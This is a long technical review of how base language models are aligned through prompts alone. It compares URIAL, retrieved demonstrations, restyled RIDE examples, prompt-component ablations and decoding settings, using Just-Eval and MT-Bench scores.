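Lin and colleagues included retrieval as a baseline in their tests of URIAL on Llama 2 7B. Their pool held about 800,000 pairs of instructions and responses, more than 80 times as many as Han's, from two training datasets, open-instruct and UltraChat. They had cleaned the data and kept pairs with longer responses. As in Han's experiment, the program searched for the instructions most similar to the question.

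Retrieved demonstrations scored 3.72 on average, compared with 3.18 for plain fixed ones and 4.33 for URIAL. Lin and colleagues conclude that well-written examples in the right style work better than examples that resemble the question.

More than half of URIAL's lead over retrieval comes from safety, where retrieval scored 2.17 and URIAL 4.29. On the other five criteria, retrieval averaged 4.03 and URIAL 4.34. URIAL includes a refusal in every prompt, whereas a retriever includes one only if it is among the closest matches, as in Han's example of the insults. The comparison therefore doesn't show that style matters more than relevance. To show that, Lin and colleagues would have had to restyle the retrieved answers and add URIAL's rules to both prompts.

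The gain over plain demonstrations is just as hard to attribute, because the retrieved answers differed from the plain ones in several ways, any of which could have raised the score. They were longer, came from other datasets, probably had more of a chat model's style, and dealt with subjects closer to the question. The model's own answers grew from 87 words to 157. The gain was largest in depth (0.95 points) and engagement (0.79), and smaller in factuality (0.44). If retrieval had helped mainly by supplying facts, factuality would probably have gained more relative to the rest.

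### Holding the style of the answers constant

A fairer test draws random and retrieved demonstrations from the same pool and has one chat model write all their answers. Han's ablation did this, and so did *ICDPO* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which tested three base models of 7 billion parameters. *ICDPO* took its questions from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour, and used Llama 2 7B Chat to write the demonstration answers. The base model sampled several replies and kept the one whose probability the demonstrations had raised most. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, then scored that reply.

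Retrieving demonstrations instead of choosing them at random raised the score from 25.6 to 50.2 for Llama 1, from 62.3 to 68.3 for Llama 2 and from 68.8 to 70.9 for Mistral. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 83.6. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, retrieval again helped Llama 1 most, by 19 points compared with about 7 for each of the others. So a stronger base model seems to get most of the benefit from any good set of chat-model answers. These results don't show whether the weaker model gained from the facts in the retrieved examples or from their form.

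*RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no benefit from retrieval on Llama 2 7B. Retrieved demonstrations scored 3.38 on Just-Eval and fixed ones 3.31, while URIAL scored 4.15. Answers with retrieved and fixed demonstrations were nearly equal in length (229 and 225 words). However, the retrieval pool came from only 40 selected examples, so the closest match must often have been barely related to the question. The appendix describes a restyled retrieval pool, but it is unclear whether the fixed examples were also restyled, so the two prompts may have differed in style.

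### Facts, format or a ready-made answer

A retrieved demonstration might help because it contains relevant facts. If the question is about growing basil, a retrieved answer about rosemary may recommend a sunny window and a pot that drains well, which is also good advice for basil. To test this, an experimenter could change a few details in the retrieved answers, keep their layout and tone, and check whether the changed details appear in the model's output. If the rosemary answer is edited to recommend a north-facing window and the model then recommends one for basil, the model took the advice from the prompt.

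Another possible test follows from *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, in which Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 7B with and without demonstrations across 100 existing questions and answers. The demonstrations made a large difference at the start of an answer but little afterward. In their method, the model writes the first ten tokens with the demonstrations in its prompt, then finishes without them, using internal activity saved from the first stage. They report better results than when the demonstrations stay in the prompt throughout.

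Their demonstrations were fixed, so they contained few relevant facts. Making the same cut after ten tokens with retrieved demonstrations would be informative. If a model relies on the facts in its demonstrations, it should do worse after the cut, and its performance should drop more than that of a model given random demonstrations. For a clean result, the experimenter would have to leave out the saved activity, which might carry some of the same information.

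Retrieval might also help by showing the right format for the task, such as verse for a poem or numbered steps for plant care. This can be tested with examples that match the type of task but not the subject. Instructions for bleeding a radiator contain nothing about basil, but they show what a practical how-to answer looks like. If they help as much as the rosemary example, the botanical facts weren't needed. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect support for this explanation. In its experiments, wrong answers borrowed from the same category of question did far less harm than answers from other categories.

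Finally, the pool may contain a near-duplicate of the question, such as "How can I get my basil plant through the winter inside?", with a chat model's full answer. The base model could then score well and look very much like a chat model by copying that answer. This is the most serious form of content leakage in retrieval, because the search is designed to find such examples and Han's prompt puts the closest one last. Removing near-duplicates from the pool would show how much of the gain remains without them.

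One can also test for copying by adding a duplicate of the test question with a wrong answer to the prompt. In classification tasks, *Z-ICL* (2022) found that models usually copied the label of a demonstration identical to the test input, whether the label was right or wrong. However, in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), a single copy of the test question improved accuracy on a sentiment task when the labels were flipped or arbitrary, but accuracy became perfect only with several copies. These results may not carry over directly to long answers, which give a model many more chances to depart from the text in its prompt.

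Demonstrations similar to the question can also mislead a model. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that in settings where demonstrations already hurt performance, replacing random ones with retrieved ones lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The longer prompts impaired reasoning, and one model sometimes answered a demonstration's question instead of the target question.

### Finding near-duplicates

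Han checked that the LIMA test set and Open Assistant shared no instances, but gives no details. A search for identical questions would miss the reworded question about basil. Lin and colleagues mention no such check when describing the retrieval baseline, and their much larger pool was more likely to contain near-duplicates. Some of their test questions come from the Self-Instruct dataset, which the open-instruct project also used for training.

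Standard filters are poor at catching reworded duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of the model Olmo 3 for programming problems equivalent to those in two benchmarks. None of the AI developers' filters it tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates it had found. A retrieval pool raises the same problem as training data, and a retriever that compares meanings will find the duplicates that a text-matching filter misses.

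The pool of demonstrations must be separate from the test questions, but that isn't enough, because a question in the pool may still paraphrase a test question. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) draws its eight demonstrations only from the training part of a dataset and keeps the same selection for every system it compares, so differences between systems can't come from different demonstrations.

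*ThinkRetrieve* (2026), which retrieves worked reasoning for mathematics problems, goes further and removes any example whose vector has a cosine similarity above 0.90 to a test question's, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The closest remaining example scored 0.898. But on one benchmark, the closest remaining example to each test question still scored 0.864 on average, so the cut-off falls within a narrow range that contains most of the closest matches. A score of 0.89 alone can't show whether an example is a paraphrase of the test question or a different problem of the same kind. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the closest pairs, and checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

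They also included a control that would suit retrieval experiments. Training on duplicates of test items raised scores on a reasoning benchmark by about 20 points, while training on the most similar items that weren't duplicates barely changed them. A prompt experiment could likewise compare near-duplicates with the closest examples that a judge has ruled aren't duplicates. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* offers another useful design. It pairs each of 318 mathematics problems with a synthetic problem that has the same solution method but a different final answer, so a model can learn the method from the demonstration but can't copy the result.

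Even a clean pool of demonstrations may not be enough with the newest base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answering a benchmark question, then writing out later test questions in their original order with the correct answers, though none were in the prompt. Such a model could give a memorised answer regardless of the demonstrations, so a new test of retrieval would need questions written after the model's training data was collected.

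## Format markers, system rules and the style of the examples

A fixed prompt such as URIAL largely avoids the problem of near-duplicates, but Lin and colleagues didn't test its markers, rules and restyled answers separately. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, removed and replaced the parts one by one. Hua and colleagues focused on the demonstrations and had a chat model rewrite them in different styles.

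### All eight combinations

Huang and colleagues divided URIAL into its format (the labels and symbols that separate questions from answers), its system rules and its demonstrations. Including or omitting each part gives eight possible prompts, and they tested all of them on the base versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using a compressed version of the largest. The models answered 100 ordinary and 100 harmful instructions from Just-Eval, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each of the benchmark's six criteria. The averages were as follows.

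| Parts in the prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the bare question) | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Format | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Rules | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Format and rules | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Demonstrations | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Format and demonstrations | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| Rules and demonstrations | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

Demonstrations mattered most. The worst prompt with demonstrations scored 4.19 on the smallest model, while the best prompt without them scored 3.81 on the largest. When the prompt included demonstrations, removing both of the other parts changed the average by no more than 0.10, and the 7B model did slightly better without those parts.

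At 70 billion parameters, adding demonstrations to the format and rules raised engagement by 1.71 points and depth by 1.67, but clarity by only 0.38. The answers also grew from 94 words to 175, which may have raised the judge's scores. Length can't explain the whole effect, because when the 7B model had rules but no Markdown format, adding demonstrations raised the average score from 3.10 to 4.34 while lengthening the answers only from 160 words to 182.

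Huang and colleagues also conclude that rules matter more than format, but their prompts make this doubtful. The prompts they counted as having no format still included the labels "Query:" and "Answer:" whenever they contained rules or demonstrations, and left out only Markdown symbols such as hash signs. The only prompt with no markers was the bare question.

A fairer estimate starts from the bare question and adds one part at a time. The format then adds 0.69 to 0.86 points, depending on model size, and the rules add a further 0.65 to 0.83, so the two contribute about equally. Demonstrations add another 0.91 to 1.02. If the demonstrations are added before the rules, however, they add 1.65 to 1.81, and the rules then change the average by between −0.11 and 0.04. The demonstrations evidently provide the same benefit as the rules, plus some that the rules can't. In later tests on MT-Bench,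 URIAL's rules also added little.

The 70B model scored 1.74 with rules alone, its lowest score, because in 161 of the 200 cases it wrote "Query:" again instead of answering. The program treated this label as the end of the answer and recorded an empty one. When the Markdown symbols were added to the same rules, the model scored 3.81. The two smaller models didn't have this problem without the symbols.

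### Safety with and without rules

Adding only the format markers made the models less safe. The 7B model's safety score fell from 2.12 to 1.47, and the larger models' scores also fell. Without the markers, the models often rambled or repeated themselves when given a harmful request, but the markers probably led them to treat the request as a question and answer it.

Adding the rules to the format raised the safety score to 3.19 for the 7B model, 3.78 for the 13B and 4.43 for the 70B, even though the prompt contained no example of a refusal. This supports the idea that the rules accounted for much of Llama 2 70B's high safety score when Lin and colleagues left only the renewable-energy demonstration in the prompt.

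URIAL's three demonstrations, which include a refusal, worked better still. With the format but no rules, they brought safety to 4.75, 4.81 and 4.97. Adding the rules raised all three scores to at least 4.95 but lowered the 7B model's helpfulness by 0.24 points. Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and helpfulness that shrinks in larger models. The 13B model's helpfulness fell by 0.04, which is too small to mean much with this number of questions.

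### When the answer has to take an exact form

A judge scoring a 200-word reply may miss small effects of format that a stricter test would reveal. Huang and colleagues also ran some of their prompts on Natural Questions, a set of 3,610 factual questions, and counted an answer as correct if its first sentence contained the right information. The 7B model scored 27.5% with the full URIAL prompt and 17.8% without the Markdown symbols, although removing them had raised its Just-Eval average from 4.19 to 4.34. This scoring penalises answers that open with a greeting or restate the question, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model knew less.

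On T-Eval, a benchmark of tool use, the format had large but inconsistent effects. The 7B model scored 4.1 on the instruction-following part with the Markdown symbols and 31.9 without them. The 13B model scored 75.5 with Markdown and 22.0 with the markers of ChatML, a format commonly used to tune chat models. These scores come from only 100 test items, but the differences are large enough to show that format matters for this kind of task.

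The full URIAL prompt can make a model worse at following precise instructions. IF-Eval contains 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. The 7B model met 26.5% of them with the bare prompt and 20.6% with URIAL, while its chat version met 41.5%. The 13B model also did worse with URIAL, and the 70B model did about the same. One possible reason is that the demonstrations always show the same kind of answer, and a base model that copies it may ignore a request for a different kind.

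*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows most clearly how much a prompt's last few characters matter. The study compared how well 120 base models and their aligned versions predicted people's decisions in bargaining and other games. The experimenters read off the probability of each valid decision word, such as "accept" or "reject", as the next token, so the models wrote no text. Each prompt ended with a line of JSON, a standard data format, that broke off where the decision belonged.

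When Shapira and colleagues replaced this ending with a looser one, such as "Answer:", the base models' total probability on valid decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%. The models may still have predicted a decision, since a continuation like "I would accept" also expresses one but starts with a different token. So the ending mainly set the form of the answer. Predicting a choice in a game is quite different from answering as an assistant, but any experiment that reads an answer from the next token has the same problem.

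Base models differ in how well they handle a chat model's format markers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had trouble with them, which also complicates a comparison in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, because the base model received plain prompts and the chat version received formatted ones. Certain philosophical words appeared in 25% to 34% of the chat version's answers to introspective questions, and in fewer than about 9% of the base model's. Post-training may have increased the use of these words, but the different formats could also explain part of the gap.

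Shapira and colleagues had more success with chat templates. When they wrapped the base models' prompts in the aligned model's template and kept the JSON ending, the base models still predicted people better than the aligned models did, with 5.3 wins for every loss. This ratio excludes pairs in which either model put too little probability on valid decisions, so it would not count any base model that the template caused to fail in this way. Llama 2 also had no trouble with ChatML in Huang and colleagues' tests. Its vocabulary has no dedicated tokens for ChatML's markers, so it processed them as ordinary characters. A base model whose vocabulary has such tokens may hardly have seen them in pre-training.

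### Swapping each part for another version

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the Markdown symbols with ChatML's markers, URIAL's rules with Llama 2 Chat's system prompt, and the demonstration answers with GPT-4's answers to the same three questions. The version of URIAL they used had a question about deep-frying a turkey instead of the one about the detective.

| Source of the demonstration answers | 7B | 13B | 70B |
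|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 4.17 to 4.23 | 4.43 to 4.50 | 4.80 to 4.83 |
| GPT-4 | 3.76 to 3.84 | 4.30 to 4.38 | 4.81 to 4.87 |

Each range covers the four combinations of format and rules. Changing only the format or only the rules never moved the average by more than 0.08, while changing the answers moved it by up to 0.47 for the 7B model. With all eight prompts, the 70B model scored higher than Llama 2 Chat, which scored at most 4.73. The 7B and 13B models always scored lower than their chat versions in this experiment.

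Most of the difference between the two sets of answers was in safety. For the 13B model with the original format and rules, using GPT-4's answers instead of URIAL's lowered the safety score from 4.95 to 3.84 but slightly raised the mean score on the other five criteria. GPT-4's answer to the question about torture offered sympathy, advice on talking to the friend and a warning against revenge, but unlike URIAL's answer, it didn't explicitly refuse to help.

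Huang and colleagues therefore inserted URIAL's sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request" into GPT-4's answer and changed nothing else. Safety scores rose from 3.50 to 3.88 for the 7B model and from 3.84 to 4.36 for the 13B. The 70B model was already at 4.92 and gained only 0.01. Adding this one sentence to a prompt of about a thousand words closed almost half of the gap to URIAL for the 13B model and about a quarter for the 7B.

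This is the most tightly controlled change in either study, because the questions, the advice and nearly all the wording stayed the same. It shows that smaller models pick up an explicit refusal more readily than an implied one. It is less clear that the added sentence counts as style, since it also states what the assistant has decided to do.

### Measuring the effect of one demonstration

Hua and colleagues asked which features of a demonstration make it useful. To compare demonstrations, they defined a measure called value impact. For a demonstration c and a criterion v, such as clarity, it is

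value impact = (1/|Q|) × Σ [v(P(q, c)) − v(P(q))],

where the sum runs over all questions q in a set Q. P(q) is the base model's answer to q without the demonstration, P(q, c) is its answer with it, and v is the judge score. If a demonstration raises the score on one question from 2 to 4 and leaves another at 3, its value impact over the two questions is 1.

Hua and colleagues calculated this for demonstrations from UltraChat (ordinary chatbot conversations) and SORRY-Bench (requests that a model should refuse). They took the questions from a part of Just-Eval that they kept separate from their later tests, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

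The best demonstration for helpfulness and clarity was a numbered guide to making coffee in a French press. The best for depth was a long letter to a landlord about a broken window, and the best for engagement was a friendly list of bands. The best for safety was a refusal to write insults about a classmate, followed by advice. From these examples, Hua and colleagues identified four helpful features: length, a human-like tone, a three-part structure (introduction, list and summary), and refusals that still offer useful information. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the examples also differ in subject and content.

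### Rewriting the same answers

A better test is to change the style of the same demonstrations. Hua and colleagues took the 20 demonstrations with the highest value impact from each source and had GPT-4o rewrite their answers. The table gives the average value impacts for the factual examples from UltraChat. "Combined" means that one rewrite used the three-part structure, greater length and human-like tone.

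| Criterion | Original | Three-part | Lengthy | Human-like | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Factuality | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Depth | 0.19 | −0.42 | 0.42 | −0.57 | 0.74 |
| Engagement | −0.56 | −1.63 | −1.47 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

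The three-part structure seems to make no difference on average, but it greatly increases helpfulness and reduces engagement by a similar amount. The combined style did far better than any single change. Selection effects don't explain its lead, because Hua and colleagues had chosen these 20 examples for their high impact in the original form, which if anything favored the originals.

For the safety examples, the refusal style did best, with an average value impact of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the unstyled answers. On safety alone, it scored 2.19 and the unstyled answers scored 1.93. All the other styles scored 0.31 or less on safety, so making an answer friendly and well organised did not make up for the lack of a clear refusal.

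The small advantage over the unstyled answers is hard to interpret because Hua and colleagues don't explain where those answers came from. SORRY-Bench contains requests but no answers, and they had a language model write answers in the styles they wanted. If a chat model wrote the unstyled answers too, those may already have had much of the refusal style.

### Random examples and the comparison with URIAL

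Hua and colleagues searched for good sets of three restyled demonstrations to use in their final prompts, and named the results RIDE. One set has three factual examples in the combined style and had an average value impact of 1.32. Another replaces one of those examples with a refusal and had an average of 1.53.

As a control, Hua and colleagues repeated the procedure five times, replacing the highest-ranked examples with 20 random ones from each source. The corresponding averages were 1.21 and 1.43. They conclude that ranking the examples by value impact is necessary, but after restyling, random examples achieved more than nine tenths of the gain. The control therefore supports the restyling more than the ranking. But it doesn't test three arbitrary examples, because the same search picked the best combination from each random sample.

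The RIDE prompts use the same rules as URIAL, so comparing them isolates the effect of the demonstrations. The next table gives the judge scores, with the average number of words per answer in brackets. The AlpacaEval scores leave out safety.

| Benchmark and base model | URIAL | RIDE, three factual examples | RIDE, two factual examples and a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just-Eval, Llama 2 7B | 4.15 (240) | 3.95 (303) | 4.16 (238) |
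| Just-Eval, Mistral 7B | 4.50 (215) | 4.55 (305) | 4.60 (253) |
| Just-Eval, OLMo 7B | 3.51 (204) | 3.41 (225) | 3.48 (190) |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 2 7B | 3.99 (239) | 4.08 (264) | 3.98 (243) |
| AlpacaEval, Mistral 7B | 4.34 (197) | 4.56 (277) | 4.47 (251) |
| AlpacaEval, OLMo 7B | 3.56 (203) | 3.62 (209) | 3.60 (192) |

The gains are modest, and most of them come with longer answers. Hua and colleagues reject length as the explanation, partly because their best prompt on AlpacaEval gave slightly shorter answers than another version of RIDE. But that prompt still gave longer answers than URIAL on all three models. Where Llama 2's answers were about as long with RIDE as with URIAL, the scores were practically equal. The exception is OLMo on AlpacaEval, where RIDE with a refusal scored a little higher with shorter answers. Hua and colleagues also had to cut parts of the RIDE demonstrations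 to fit OLMo's small context window.

On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, the three factual examples beat URIAL by 0.23 points for Llama 2, 0.28 for Mistral and 0.32 for OLMo. Hua and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the responses to a subset of the questions with definite answers. The share of correct answers rose from 20% to 27.5% for Llama 2, from 32.5% to 42.5% for Mistral and from 30% to 35% for OLMo. A grader's preference for long answers should affect this check less than it affects the scores out of 10. But judging by the percentages, the sample was only about 20 two-turn questions, so the gains would amount to two to four answers per model.

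### Style and added detail

Hua and colleagues argue that style causes the improvement. In their causal model, both the content and the style of a demonstration affect the output. Their rewriting changes only the style, partly because a language model that alters the content might introduce false information.

The rewritten answers don't meet this condition. GPT-4o wrote the combined-style versions under an instruction to make the points "lengthy and sufficiently detailed". The original coffee guide recommended water just below boiling, and the rewrite added a temperature of about 200°F (93°C). A short paragraph on the taste of durian became five numbered points that added its custard-like texture, hints of almond and vanilla, and a possible metallic aftertaste. The rewrite also removed the opening remark that the assistant had no personal experience of the fruit.

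Few of the test questions are likely to be about coffee or durian, so these details hardly leak any answers. But they show the base model how specific an answer should be. A model that imitates them may give more facts, and a judge may reward those facts more than the greeting or the list. The 0.84-point gain from the combined style therefore measures the effect of the whole rewrite, and we can't tell how much would remain if the new answers contained only the information in the old ones.

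The human-like rewrites could change the tone of the examples without adding information. They tripled the average value impact from 0.18 to 0.54, but factuality also rose by 0.48 points, which a friendlier tone alone shouldn't cause. Either GPT-4o changed more than the tone, or the pleasant style of the answers influenced its judgement of their accuracy. GPT-4o was both the rewriter and the judge, so it may also have favoured answers that resembled its own writing.

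The combined style may also come partly from URIAL. The instruction to GPT-4o included a sample answer about deep-frying a turkey, one of the questions in the version of URIAL that Huang and colleagues tested. The sample has a cheerful greeting, numbered steps and a closing reminder. So the experiment partly shows that GPT-4o can reproduce this kind of answer for new questions, which is useful in practice but is weaker evidence of which features of the answer matter.

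A cleaner rewrite would keep every claim in the answer, including numbers, examples and warnings, as well as the order of the claims, the approximate length and the decision to help or refuse. An experimenter could isolate tone by changing only the greeting, pronouns and phrasing, or isolate layout by turning the same sentences into a list. People, or a model that didn't do the rewriting, could then list the claims in both versions and discard the pair if the claims differ.

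The experimenter could also make the reverse change, adding the water temperature and the other new details to the original coffee guide but keeping its plain tone and layout. Comparing all four versions (plain or restyled, with or without the added details) would show how much each change contributes and whether they reinforce each other. A fifth version, in which GPT-4o paraphrases the original without changing its style, would show whether having GPT-4o write the answer helps by itself.

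## Wrong answers, more examples and decoding settings: tests on MT-Bench

Rewriting a demonstration's answer changes its style but keeps it paired with the right question. Zhao and colleagues instead paired questions with the wrong answers, and they also tried prompts with only the questions or only the answers. In other experiments, they changed how a program picks tokens from a base model's probabilities, put up to 250 demonstrations in the prompt, and tuned models on the same examples for comparison.

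### Eighty questions and their follow-ups

The main benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions on writing, role-play, reasoning, mathematics, coding, extracting information from a text, science and the humanities. Each question has two turns, and the second usually depends on the first. In one question, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10.

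*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 85% of comparisons without ties, while humans agreed with each other in 81%. GPT-4 agreed with people most often when the two models differed a lot in quality, so this result gives little reason to trust score differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between two prompts.

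URIAL matched or beat several chat models on Lin and colleagues' benchmark, only 8% of which came from MT-Bench. It did much worse on MT-Bench itself.

| Base model | URIAL, turn 1 | Chat version, turn 1 | URIAL, turn 2 | Chat version, turn 2 | URIAL, average | Chat version, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
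| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Across the nine pairs that Zhao and colleagues compared, the chat version outscored URIAL by an average of 0.84 points on the first turn and 2.04 on the second. On the first turn, URIAL scored higher only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their original tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL closed about 35% of the first-turn gap between the base model without demonstrations and the chat version. Ponce and Etchegoyhen's Just-Eval scores for the same model give nearly the same figure, 34%.

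The prompt generally works less well on follow-up questions. AI2, which supplied most of the URIAL scores above, lists 11 base models, and all of them scored 1.0 to 2.4 points lower on the second turn than on the first. Only one of Zhao and colleagues' nine chat versions dropped by more than a point.

Newer base models didn't always do better with URIAL. Llama 3 70B averaged 6.40, compared with 7.11 for its predecessor, and most of the gap came from the second turn. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best demonstrations may differ between base models, and that URIAL's demonstrations suit the older models available when Lin and colleagues chose them.

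The scores by subject show that the gap can have different causes. Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL was furthest behind its chat version in mathematics (3.25 against 6.50) and fairly close in the humanities (9.00 against 9.80), which fits the idea that Meta's later training added some ability. GPT-4's base model was furthest behind in the humanities (5.93 against 9.95). It is very unlikely to have lacked the knowledge, because the far smaller Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 8.95 there with the same prompt. It probably often mishandled the conversation instead, especially the follow-ups.

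### How the program picks each token

A language model's next-token probabilities come from scores, z, one for each token in its vocabulary. Decoding settings are the rules by which a program turns these scores into a choice of token. One of them, the temperature T, enters the calculation like this:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

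Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a top-p of 0.6 keeps the first two, and a top-p of 1 keeps the whole vocabulary. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing positive scores by the penalty and multiplying negative scores by it. A penalty of 1 therefore changes nothing.

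Lin and colleagues ran URIAL with a temperature of 0, a top-p of 1 and a repetition penalty of 1.15, but didn't discuss this choice. By default, MT-Bench varies the temperature by subject and uses no repetition penalty. Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of temperature and top-p, each with and without the penalty. These are some of the first-turn scores for Mistral 7B v0.2.

| Decoding settings | No demonstrations | URIAL | Chat version |
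|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, top-p 1, penalty 1.15 | 6.61 | 7.00 | 7.62 |
| Temperature 0, top-p 1, no penalty | 5.91 | 7.04 | 7.78 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.6, penalty 1.15 | 5.51 | 7.26 | 7.97 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 1, penalty 1.15 | 1.78 | 2.39 | 7.48 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 1, no penalty | 3.61 | 6.17 | 7.74 |

With URIAL's decoding settings, the base model scored 6.61 without any demonstrations, and the full prompt added only 0.39 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that decoding is an overlooked reason for the success of in-context alignment. The result also fits a hypothesis in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that very simple changes to a base model's output probabilities can make it follow instructions.

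The penalty alone raised Mistral's score without demonstrations by 0.70 points. Base models often respond to a question by repeating it, as Lin and colleagues had noticed, and a penalty on repeated words discourages this. But for Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the score without demonstrations only from 6.14 to 6.30 and lowered the score with URIAL from 7.34 to 6.90. Combined with sampling from the whole vocabulary, it ruined the answers of both base models, possibly because the penalty applies to more and more common words as the text grows, so the program picks rare ones.

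The chat version scored between 7.40 and 7.97 in all 12 combinations with the penalty. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that alignment concentrates a model's probability on fewer tokens, which makes random sampling less likely to pick a bad one. URIAL gave the base model some of the same stability, with scores from 6.64 to 7.39 excluding the one very low-scoring combination.

The conclusion about decoding needs some qualification, because the comparison of 6.61 with 7.00 uses the settings that most favour the unprompted base model. Across the 12 combinations with the penalty, 6.61 is the base model's best score, and URIAL's advantage ranges from 0.39 to 2.33. Demonstrations made a much bigger difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, even with URIAL's decoding settings. On that benchmark's 805 instructions, Mistral 7B v0.2 won 2.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo without demonstrations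 and 8.2% with URIAL, after a correction for length.

The decoding tests also give a rough idea of the noise in MT-Bench scores. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which top-p never excludes. The scores at different top-p values should therefore have been identical, but they differed by up to 0.22 points.

### Every subset of the three demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues used a version of URIAL with three demonstrations, none of which is a refusal. One covers types of renewable energy, one adds up the clips a girl called Natalia sold in two months, and one explains how to deep-fry a turkey. They tested all eight subsets of these demonstrations, from none to all three, on Mistral 7B v0.2, with and without the rules.

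First-turn scores rose with the number of demonstrations, from about 6.5 with none to about 7.0 with all three. The rules made no clear difference to scores on either turn. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Just-Eval, rules helped considerably when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but much of that benefit was in safety, which MT-Bench doesn't cover.

Second-turn scores tended to fall as Zhao and colleagues added demonstrations. With the complete prompt, the base model scored 5.55 on the second turn, slightly less than the 5.68 it scored without any prompt.

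### Questions with the wrong answers

In the mismatch test, Zhao and colleagues kept the decoding settings fixed and changed which answers were paired with which questions. They ran it with URIAL's three demonstrations and again with those three plus three more that they had selected for their effect on MT-Bench scores. The table gives first-turn scores.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2, three | Llama 3.1 8B, three | Mistral 7B v0.2, six | Llama 3.1 8B, six |
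|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers shifted to the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers, another category | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

A prompt with only the questions did worse than one with no demonstrations in every column. It still shows what users ask about, but it looks like a list of questions, so a base model may well continue it with another question.

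Removing the questions from the prompt preserves the answers' tone, layout and length. Given three demonstrations, Mistral scored 6.94 when the prompt had only the answers and 6.99 when it also had the questions, a difference well within the noise. So nearly all of the small gain from URIAL's demonstrations came from the answers.

However, removing the questions may leave much of their content in the prompt, because URIAL's answers tend to restate them. The turkey answer opens by offering help with "your question about deep frying a turkey", and the arithmetic answer repeats how many clips Natalia sold. A model can therefore work out what the user asked and see that the answer fits.

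In the shifted condition, every correct answer moved along by one position, so the question about renewable energy might be paired with instructions for frying a turkey. The prompt still contained all the questions and answers in the same style, but the answers no longer matched the questions. Mistral's score fell to 5.04, 1.90 points below its score with the answers alone. A base model evidently takes account of whether the answers in its prompt address the questions.

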